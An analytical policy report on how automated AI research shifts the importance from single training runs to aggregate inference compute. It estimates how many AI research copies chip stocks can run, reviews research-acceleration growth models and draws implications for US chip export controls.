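# Aggregate inference compute under automated AI research, and what it means for chip controls

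## The claim, and the uses of compute it distinguishes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, and the computing power of those chips, or compute, is one of the main inputs to AI progress. The word can mean either the stock of chips a company or country has available or the number of operations those chips perform. For years, AI policymakers focused mainly on one use of compute, the training run, which is the single large computation that produces a new model. Bigger runs had produced better models, so a government that wanted to slow a rival could try to keep it from assembling enough chips for the next run.

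Since about the end of 2024, some analysts have argued that automated AI research would make a developer's aggregate compute matter more than its largest training run. Aggregate compute is all the compute a developer can deploy at one time across all its sites. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments, and "automated AI research" here means that they do most of it. A developer's research staff would then consist largely of software, and its size would depend on how many chips the developer had to run it on. The scarce input would be aggregate compute, especially the share that runs AI researchers. This matters for US restrictions on the sale of AI chips to China, because a restriction that makes one huge training run difficult may do little to stop a rival from running a great many AI researchers on smaller groups of chips.

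### What a developer does with its chips

A company such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has five main uses for compute.

A developer trains a model by starting with arbitrary numbers and adjusting them over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. Later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, that training may take tens of thousands of chips, while the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Running it is called inference, the compute it uses is inference compute, and each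 running instance working on its own task is a copy.

Developers also use existing models to generate text, worked solutions or feedback, and then train new models on this synthetic data. The computation that generates the data is inference, but its purpose is training, and Heim expected the line between the two to blur over time. He cited AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, as a precedent.

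Developers also use compute for experiments. Before committing a new idea to an expensive training run, they test it in small trials first and sometimes in runs close to frontier scale. Much of this compute goes into training small models that are never used for anything else.

A fourth use is running models for the developer's own staff. These are mostly coding agents, which can execute code and use other tools over many steps without a person typing each instruction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Automated AI research would be this same use on a very large scale.

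The last use of compute is serving customers, which brings in the revenue that pays for chips but competes with every other use. Heim described constant competition inside the leading companies, where each chip that goes to research is one fewer for deployment.

The same chips can move between most of these uses, which is why it makes sense to speak of a total. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by enough to offset about 85% of that drop, and researchers told the company they had found other uses for the compute. This example covers only reinforcement learning at one company over one week, but it suggests that regulating a single kind of run could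 push much of the compute into other uses.

The uses differ in what they require of the hardware. A large training run spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it needs fast links between them and usually a single big cluster. Two copies of an AI researcher need to exchange no more information than two human colleagues would. In the March 2025 article *Ban the H20*, Venkat Somala, a former staff member of the US House committee on China, argued that China's many small, disconnected clusters are poorly suited to frontier training but can still run models.

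### What US chip export controls are

Export controls restrict the supply of goods or technology to foreign buyers by requiring the seller to get a licence, which the government can refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the American rules on chips. Since 2022 these have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and the services of manufacturers like TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and others. Heim describes these three restrictions in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

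The rules have to specify which chips count as advanced, and the first version left a gap. As Somala recounts, the 2022 thresholds were based on a chip's arithmetic performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, released a version, the H800, that was still legal to sell to China, and Chinese companies stockpiled it until the bureau closed the gap in October 2023. Link speed matters most for building a large training cluster and hardly at all for running many separate copies of a model. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor that supplies it with data, to the controls. Heim thought this addition probably affected running models more than training them, though he did not think the official documents gave this as a motive.

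These rules mostly limit hardware and let buyers choose what to compute with it. If the most important use changes, the chips worth restricting may change too.

### Four propositions

The claim about aggregate compute is easier to test in pieces. It contains four propositions, and each could be true or false separately:

1. An actor's total compute matters more to AI progress than its largest single training run.
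2. Within the total, the compute that runs AI researchers matters more than the compute for experiments.
3. The total that counts belongs to a particular actor, which may be a country, a company or a single research programme.
4. Chip controls should therefore target the total.

Developers whose largest training runs are the same size can have very different amounts of total compute. Suppose one developer has a million chips and a rival has 150,000 of the same kind, and each trains a model on 100,000 chips for three months. Their models may be equally good. But during training, the larger developer has 900,000 chips left for other work and the smaller one has 50,000, a ratio of eighteen to one. Afterwards, with every chip free, the larger developer can run nearly seven times as many copies of its model. If those copies do the research, the larger developer should pull ahead in the next generation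 of models. If progress still comes mainly from making the largest run larger, the extra 850,000 chips give it much less of an advantage, unless it can link them up for a bigger run.

Total compute might matter a great deal even if the number of AI researchers isn't what limits progress. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method needs chips to test it. If the number of researchers doubles while the stock of chips stays fixed, each has less compute for experiments, and at some point the additional researchers mostly wait. A developer in that position would still want more compute, but to run experiments rather than more researchers. It would want somewhat different chips, and a government trying to hold it back would want to restrict different ones.

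The argument also depends on who owns the chips. Ten companies with 100,000 chips each are not equivalent to one research programme with a million, because they keep their weights and results from one another and repeat each other's work. We can use national totals to compare the pace of research only if somebody can pool each country's chips, or if the leading company's share tracks the country's.

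The "therefore" in the last proposition, on chip controls, depends on further assumptions. Even if total compute sets the pace, controls aimed at it could be a poor tool if they took longer to work than research took to automate, and Somala himself put the usual lag at one to two years. A rival might also need one frontier training run before it had any model capable of research, and blocking that run might be easier than limiting total compute.

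The early policy writing did not separate these questions. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim said that having ten times a competitor's compute meant having essentially ten times as many AI agents, or "employees", helping with research and development. A few months later, Somala made automated research one of three reasons to restrict chips suited to inference. He said it needs inference compute for the agents and training compute for the experiments they propose, but he also called inference capacity a primary determinant of the speed of innovation, and he did not estimate how much faster research goes when the number of agents doubles. Heim's RAND commentary, which first appeared in April 2025, used the idea of "virtual employees" to argue that total compute is the better measure of national strength. He listed AI research as only one of their tasks, alongside drug discovery and logistics,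 so his argument would hold even if automated research failed, whereas Somala's depends on it much more.

### How far the automation of research has gone

When these pieces appeared, automated AI research was mostly a forecast. By late 2026, developers were publishing figures on it. Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself* that benchmarks outsiders can run cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. The evidence therefore has to come from inside the companies, and nearly all of it is self-reported.

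Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents the company's main measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index places each piece of AI research and development on a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates" and can do large portions of a task under close human direction, while AI at AL4 "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

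How Anthropic built the index affects how far to trust it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic used its own models to grade their contribution. The rise from 1% to 26% is also partly due to how the index counts tasks, since a task counts only once it reaches AL4. A moderate improvement across many tasks just below AL4 would produce the same jump.

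On September 6, OpenAI announced that, according to its own measurements, it had met its goal of creating an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's supporting data describe a more limited system than the label suggests. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

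METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided something closer to an outside check in November, after spending eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80%.

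This is the best evidence so far that progress can speed up without a matching speed-up in training runs, and to that extent it supports looking beyond the largest run. It does not show that the number of copies caused the speed-up, since better models, more copies and more experiments could each have contributed. Readers also cannot check much of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly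 how much.

Staff report much larger gains from AI than the benchmark trend suggests. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The two numbers cover different periods and measure different things. Still, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity alongside a twofold gain in the pace of progress would be consistent with progress rising much less than proportionally with research effort.

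Anthropic has since gone further in its formal statements. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company told investors on November 10 that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with acknowledged uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. False statements in an investor filing carry legal risk, so the determination deserves more weight than a blog post, but it is still a forecast. On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before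 using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. That rule restricts a use of inference compute, whereas earlier proposals for slowing AI down mostly targeted training runs. Outsiders cannot yet verify that Anthropic follows this rule, an objection raised in *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches.

The developers have also given figures for how much they use agents. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. OpenAI measured running time instead. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, a ratio that had been below one before June. An hour of an agent's running time may produce far more or far less than an hour of a researcher's work, and neither company has published a way to convert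 between the two.

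## How many AI researchers a stock of chips can run

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that, once training ends, the same chips can run a very large number of copies of the model. A developer could therefore have a large automated research staff as soon as its model is ready. Two rules of thumb, one for training compute and one for inference compute, give a rough estimate of that staff's size.

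### From a training run to a number of copies

Language models read and write text as tokens, short chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. To generate one token, a model uses each of its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, in which case N counts only those. Training takes about three times as many operations per token: about 2N for the model to make a prediction, and about 4N for working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

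If the run lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second. When the same cluster generates text, with its chips equally busy, each token costs only 2N operations:

tokens per second = (6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T

The total rate at which a cluster can run the model it trained depends only on the amount of training text and the length of the training run. Model size and the number of chips cancel out, because a larger model needs a larger cluster to finish training in the same time, and that cluster can then run the larger model at the same total rate.

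Suppose, as an illustration with round numbers, that a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The cluster can then generate about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough to run about 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. That speed is close to the human pace estimated in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day.

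The chips rarely do as much useful arithmetic when generating text as when training, so assuming they stay equally busy overestimates the number of copies. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips reach between 5% and 30% of their theoretical maximum when running models. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. It used 40% of the maximum when projecting a leading company's total compute, but only 10% for the models OpenAI served to customers in 2024. If the chips do a quarter as much useful arithmetic when generating text as they did in training, they can run about 145,000 copies instead of 580,000.

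The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of the compute in some training runs. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the initial training of its Grok 4 model. A developer that did the same without lengthening training would need a cluster twice as large, which could then run twice as many copies of the model.

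These figures all cover a single training cluster. A developer with ten times as many chips as it used for the training run could run ten times as many copies, or about 1.45 million on the lower estimate, if it used the chips for nothing else. The number of copies therefore depends on the developer's total stock of chips as well as on the training run, which determines how many copies each chip can support. The figures also go out of date quickly, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

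### Why memory often sets the limit

Chips do less arithmetic when generating text than during training, mainly because they spend so much time waiting for data. A chip keeps the model's weights in memory and has to move them into its processors before it can calculate with them. During training this takes relatively little time, because the chip already has the whole text and can work on thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. When a model writes, it has to finish one token before it can start the next. A chip running a single copy therefore reads all the weights, does about two operations with each parameter to produce one token, and then reads all the weights again.

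This can leave more than 99.6% of an Nvidia H100's processing capacity unused. By Dean's figures, the chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and read about 3.6 terabytes a second from memory. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the chip can read 1.8 trillion parameters a second. At two operations per parameter, its processors then do only 3.6 trillion operations a second.

Developers get around this by batching, or generating text for many copies at once. The chip reads each part of the weights once and uses it to calculate the next token for every copy in the batch. If the weights were all an H100 had to read, a batch of about 280 copies would keep its processors fully busy.

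But each copy also needs stored context, a record of what it has read and written so far. Engineers call this the key-value cache. Copies working on different problems can't share stored context, and the chip generally has to read all of a copy's stored context to produce that copy's next token. Batching lets more copies share each read of the weights, but it doesn't reduce the amount of stored context the chip has to read for each copy.

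Suppose a chip reads B bytes a second, the weights take up W bytes, and each copy's stored context takes up K bytes. When memory is the limit, a batch of b copies produces about:

total tokens per second = bB / (W + bK)

If a chip runs b copies of a model in a batch, each copy generates B / (W + bK) tokens per second, where B is the chip's memory bandwidth, W is the size of the weights, and K is the size of each copy's stored context. Adding copies raises the total output but slows every copy. The gains shrink as stored context becomes most of what the chip has to read, and the total can never exceed B/K. The chip may run out of memory before it gets near that limit, since it has to hold the weights and all the stored context.

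Long research tasks make this worse because K grows with every token a copy keeps in its context. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth typically limits how fast a model generates text with a long context, but not how fast it reads that context in. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore run models well even if it is a poor choice for training. Fast memory is also expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a May 2026 finding that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chips' component costs.

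### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Dean worked through a case of this kind to estimate how many AI researchers a leading company could run in 2027. His projection assumed that the company would design its own inference chip with 60 times the silicon area of an H100, 100 times its arithmetic performance, 200 times its memory bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model in his example has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each.

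To run as many copies as possible, Dean loads a full set of weights onto each of 1,000 chips. After he sets aside 1.8 terabytes for miscellaneous uses, each chip has 11 terabytes left for stored context, which he calculates is enough for 440 copies. A chip has to read 16 terabytes to generate one token for every copy, so at 720 terabytes a second, each copy can generate 45 tokens a second.

To run copies as fast as practical, he spreads each set of weights over ten chips and lets only ten copies share it. Ten chips together read memory ten times as fast as one, and they have far less stored context to read. Each copy now generates 1,350 tokens a second, but the 1,000 chips support only 1,000 copies.

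| For 1,000 projected chips | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Copies in each batch | 440 | 10 |
| Memory read for each step | 16 terabytes | 5.3 terabytes |
| Tokens a second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Number of copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Total tokens a second | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

In the fast arrangement, each copy runs thirty times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls about fifteenfold. The loss occurs because weights make up about 95% of what the chips read, and each reading serves only ten copies.

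A developer might still accept that loss for work that has to happen in order, such as tracking down a fault where each test depends on the result of the last one. Extra slow copies would not finish such a job any sooner. Dean expected developers to value speed and the number of copies roughly equally during 2027, then to shift slightly toward speed in 2028 as additional copies became less useful. On his figures, moderate speed reduces total output much less than extreme speed does. He projected that in the first quarter of 2027, 4,000 chips would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each. That is about 17 million tokens a second for every 1,000 chips, only a little below the output of the slow arrangement.

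The 440,000 figure looks too high, however. Dean describes a model with 250 layers and an internal width of 50,000 numbers, and he gives each copy a context of 20,000 tokens. A standard design stores two sets of 50,000 numbers per token in each layer, which at half a byte per number comes to 250 gigabytes per copy. Only 44 copies of that size would fit on a chip. Fitting 440 requires a design that shrinks the stored context tenfold. Such designs exist, but Dean doesn't say he is assuming one.

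The memory each copy needs affects both how many copies can run and how much total output falls when they run faster. At 250 gigabytes per copy, the slow arrangement supports 44,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, while the fast one still supports 1,000 copies at about 960 tokens a second, so choosing speed cuts total output by only about half. The more compact design would run into the same limit if each copy had to keep 200,000 tokens in context instead of 20,000, which is plausible for an agent working through a large codebase.

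The slow arrangement also uses almost all of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Generating 19.8 million tokens a second with a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the theoretical maximum for 1,000 of these chips at the precision Dean assumed. Real chips fall well short of their maximum. At 40% of it, they would generate about 8 million tokens a second, and the fast arrangement would reduce output by a factor of six rather than fifteen.

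Dean also gives two different estimates for the end of 2027. In his summary, the leading company runs about a million copies at 500 words a second, using 6% of its compute. In his table for the last quarter of that year, it runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Since 500 words is about 670 tokens, total output in the summary is about 2.6 times that in the table. Dean also assumes in the table that the company has by then built a more capable model with 2 trillion parameters instead of 10 trillion. The forecast is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, in the hundreds of thousands of copies, and it depends on the very rapid progress that *AI 2027* describes.

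Dean's example also shows that running models can require fast connections between chips. A fast copy of a very large model runs on several chips at once, and his figure of 1,350 tokens a second assumes that the links among those ten chips never slow it down.

### How long reasoning reduces the number of copies

The calculations so far count tokens but leave out how many a copy needs to do its work well. Since OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, developers have improved results by having models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes many more tokens per answer.

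Ord argues that if models reach a given level of performance this way, the same chips will support fewer copies. If a developer uses 100 times as much compute to run each copy, it can run only 1% as many copies at once as it could of an equally capable model that gained its ability in training. Ord adds that one could equally think of the number of copies as unchanged and each copy as working a hundred times more slowly. Either way, the chips do 1% as much human-equivalent work in a day, so the 145,000 copies in the earlier illustration would do the work of 1,450.

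Ord was responding partly to a much larger estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In October 2024, Amodei estimated that the chips used to train a model could run "millions" of copies of it, and that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ord argues that such an estimate depends on how the model became capable.

The 3D/T formula helps explain why. Suppose one developer multiplies its training compute by ten and splits the increase evenly between parameters and data. It trains on about three times as many tokens, so if the run takes the same time, its larger cluster can run about three times as many copies as before. Another developer keeps its old cluster and has its existing model do ten times as much reasoning. Ord cites an estimate that this improves performance about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute. The second developer's system may be about as capable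 as the first's, but its cluster can run only a tenth as many copies as before. The number could fall further because longer reasoning adds to each copy's stored context, so fewer copies fit in a batch.

Developers can save some of this compute by using long reasoning only where it helps. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler, more intuitive task. An automated research staff could work the same way, with most copies using little compute on routine coding and a few using much more on difficult questions.

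A developer might also use distillation, which trains a new model to produce the slower model's answers directly. If the new model matches the old one's performance without extra reasoning, the chips can again run as many copies as before. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating this cycle. Searching through possible moves made it stronger, and training then taught it to choose similar moves without the search. Ord thought it unclear whether the same approach would improve language models much, and he saw the lack of successful examples by October 2025 as a reason for doubt.

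### From copies to researchers

Converting a number of copies into a number of researchers requires an assumption about how much work each copy does. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, which uses figures from around September 2025, shows how much the answer depends on that assumption. Epoch AI thought OpenAI used about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run models. It combined this figure with a guess at the size of GPT-5, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, and checked the result against the number of messages ChatGPT sends. Its median estimate was about 19 trillion tokens a day.

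If a GPT-5 token were worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 80 million people. Epoch AI also made an estimate from software tasks that METR had used to compare AI systems with people. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that would take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

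Epoch AI compared this with an older method, which divides a stock of compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain and gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips. A rougher estimate by the blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, falls in between. *Compute as People* uses prices to estimate that running an H100 for half an hour replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents, running around the clock, would do nearly 3 million eight-hour days of work each day. This is well within Epoch AI's interval, but the interval is so wide that many different estimates would fall within it.

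With its chips a quarter as busy as in training, the illustrative training cluster generates about 125 billion tokens a day. By the same conversion, it could do the daily work of 16,000 to 156,000 people if its model were as efficient as GPT-5 was on METR's tasks. Even 16,000 would be a large addition to the frontier AI companies' combined staff, which is around 10,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, provided the copies could do the staff's jobs. Epoch AI's conversion from tokens to workers applies only to tasks that the model can already perform, and short software tasks with a checkable result are among the easiest for it.

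Anthropic reports about 30,000 agents running at a time on its most-used internal platform, which is the closest available figure to an observed count. That is about a fifth of the 145,000 copies from the illustrative training run, but it isn't a measure of how many agents Anthropic could run, because its chips have other uses and the count leaves out agents on its other platforms. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them, so developers probably have few idle chips for additional agents.

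An agent in this count is also a much less precise unit than a researcher, since one engineer may run several agents at once and an agent may spend much of its time waiting for a program to finish. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. That average doesn't separate useful work from repeated failed attempts or show how many tokens each decision used.

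METR's investigation of Anthropic found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant, The Indian Express reports. METR also concluded, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An additional agent therefore provides more assistance, and how much research that produces depends partly on the people directing it.

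Those people can limit how much the agents get done. By June 2026, human review had become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Doubling the number of agents would then mostly lengthen the queue for review. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If they do, the same 30,000 agents could accomplish considerably more without more chips.

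## How more copies turn into research progress

In the economics of innovation, the pace of progress depends on how much research effort goes in and how much technology already exists. Most models of automated AI research use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods a developer uses on its chips, and dA/dt is how fast A improves. R is the combined research effort of people and AI systems, and δ is a constant that converts effort into progress.

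The exponent λ is the duplication exponent. If λ is one, doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. Economists usually assume it is lower, because people working on a problem at the same time repeat some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A = δR^λ/A^β, so if β is one, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises to compensate.

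Suppose a developer has ten times as much research effort and nothing else changes. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). If λ is 0.3, it becomes only about twice as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, the developer would need 100 times the effort if λ is 0.5 and more than 2,000 times if λ is 0.3.

Nobody has a reliable value for λ. If research effort at Anthropic rose twelvefold, matching the productivity gain its staff reported to METR, the 1.9-fold speed-up in its models' benchmark scores implies a λ of about 0.26. People may well overestimate their own gains, in which case λ is higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.40, the average of earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. At that value, ten times the effort would make progress 25 times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn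 that such estimates come from years when compute was also growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. A value below one seems more plausible for copies of a single model, because they are likely to have many of the same ideas.

### Speed and quality

A developer can also use its chips to run fewer copies faster. If every researcher worked twice as fast, they would repeat no more of each other's work than before, so the pace of progress could double even with a low λ.

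Dean's projected 1,000 chips could run either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 copies that each work thirty times as fast. If progress is proportional to speed and λ applies only to the number of copies, the fast copies produce more progress whenever λ is below about 0.56. They produce 1.4 times as much when λ is 0.5 and nearly five times as much when it is 0.3. This advantage would shrink if the fast copies spent much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

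The growth equation also puts no limit on how much additional copies can contribute, although they can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Even with λ at 0.3, a million times as many copies would make progress 63 times as fast. In July 2026, Epoch AI argued for adding such a limit to the standard model as a separate parameter.

Quality may matter more than speed or the number of copies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. It measures quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. It cites estimates that one extra point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, is worth 16% to 35% more copies. But those estimates go back to 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues consider them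 out of date.

An exchange rate like this also assumes that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a better one. Chan and colleagues doubt this, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

### When AI researchers improve their own software

If AI systems do the research, better software increases the research effort that the same chips can supply. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what this does to the growth equation when AI does all the work. If Z is the stock of chips and A measures how efficiently AI uses them, research effort is Z multiplied by A. Substituting this for R gives:

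dA/dt = δZ^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds more research effort than it takes to find the next one, so progress keeps accelerating even with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held fixed. This would be a software intelligence explosion. If λ is less than β, progress slows down as ideas get harder to find.

Chan and colleagues use their averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. But the 90% intervals for two of the three research areas behind those averages include values at which progress would slow down.

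Ord adds that developers can't use each improvement immediately, because they first have to do the research, train a new model and deploy it. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it stays fixed, growth can still be very fast, but unlike in the simplest explosive models, it can't reach infinity in finite time. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although developers can improve an existing model more quickly with further training.

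### Tadepalli's model of AI research

These calculations assume that AI does all of the research, as does Forethought's influential *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when people still do some of the work. It bears directly on the claim about aggregate compute because it defines compute as the inference compute that runs AI researchers, excluding training and experiments.

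Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts by objecting to measuring research effort as a single total. That measure implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and he rejects the same assumption about large numbers of copies of a weak model.

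He therefore divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of chips gives effective compute, which is total AI research labour measured in human researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly separates the share of research tasks AI performs from its productivity at them.

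Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, and counts a model as more capable only if it can do something new. A model that writes better code at the same cost, for example, has become more efficient. This assumes that enough mediocre work can replace excellent work within any one task. He concedes that the assumption brings back part of his own objection, but he finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

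The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits overall progress. Their elasticity of substitution, σ, lies between zero and one and measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. No direct estimate exists, so Tadepalli takes the value 0.61 from a model of AI's effect on the economy.

He shows that total research output can never exceed either of two limits:

- all the labour available, which is the number of human researchers plus effective compute
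- the number of human researchers divided by (1 − capability)^(1/(1−σ)), which is how much research they can support while some tasks still need a person

The table applies his formula to a few cases to show how much these limits matter. It gives total research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 100 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
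|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | about 370 |

When AI can do half the tasks, having ten times as many chips increases research output by less than 30%. With λ at 0.5, the pace of progress rises by about 13%. The gain is small because people already spend all their time on the tasks AI can't do, and faster progress on the other tasks doesn't help them much. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same increase in chips multiplies output by six and the pace by about 2.5.

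Greater capability isn't enough by itself either. If AI labour stays at ten times human labour, raising capability from 50% to 90% increases output from 4.3 to 11, which is the maximum. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less AI labour.

### The two conditions for an explosion

An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1%, and μ the percentage by which the share of human-only tasks falls. Tadepalli's two conditions are:

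- efficiency returns, λη/β, must be greater than one
- capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), must be greater than one

If efficiency returns are above one, each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles effective compute. If capability returns are above one, each doubling more than doubles the amount of research that people can support while some tasks still need human work. The lower of the two returns eventually determines whether progress accelerates.

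Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 by comparing growth in efficiency, which he puts at about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, which he puts at about 2.4-fold. The result is barely above one and depends heavily on how he combines four sources. The fall in the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance, which gets half the weight, would imply returns of 1.36 on its own. A study of training methods that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale would imply about 0.1.

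Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then uses METR's records of how long people took to do its test tasks to work out how much research consists of long tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person, and that capability returns are 3.45.

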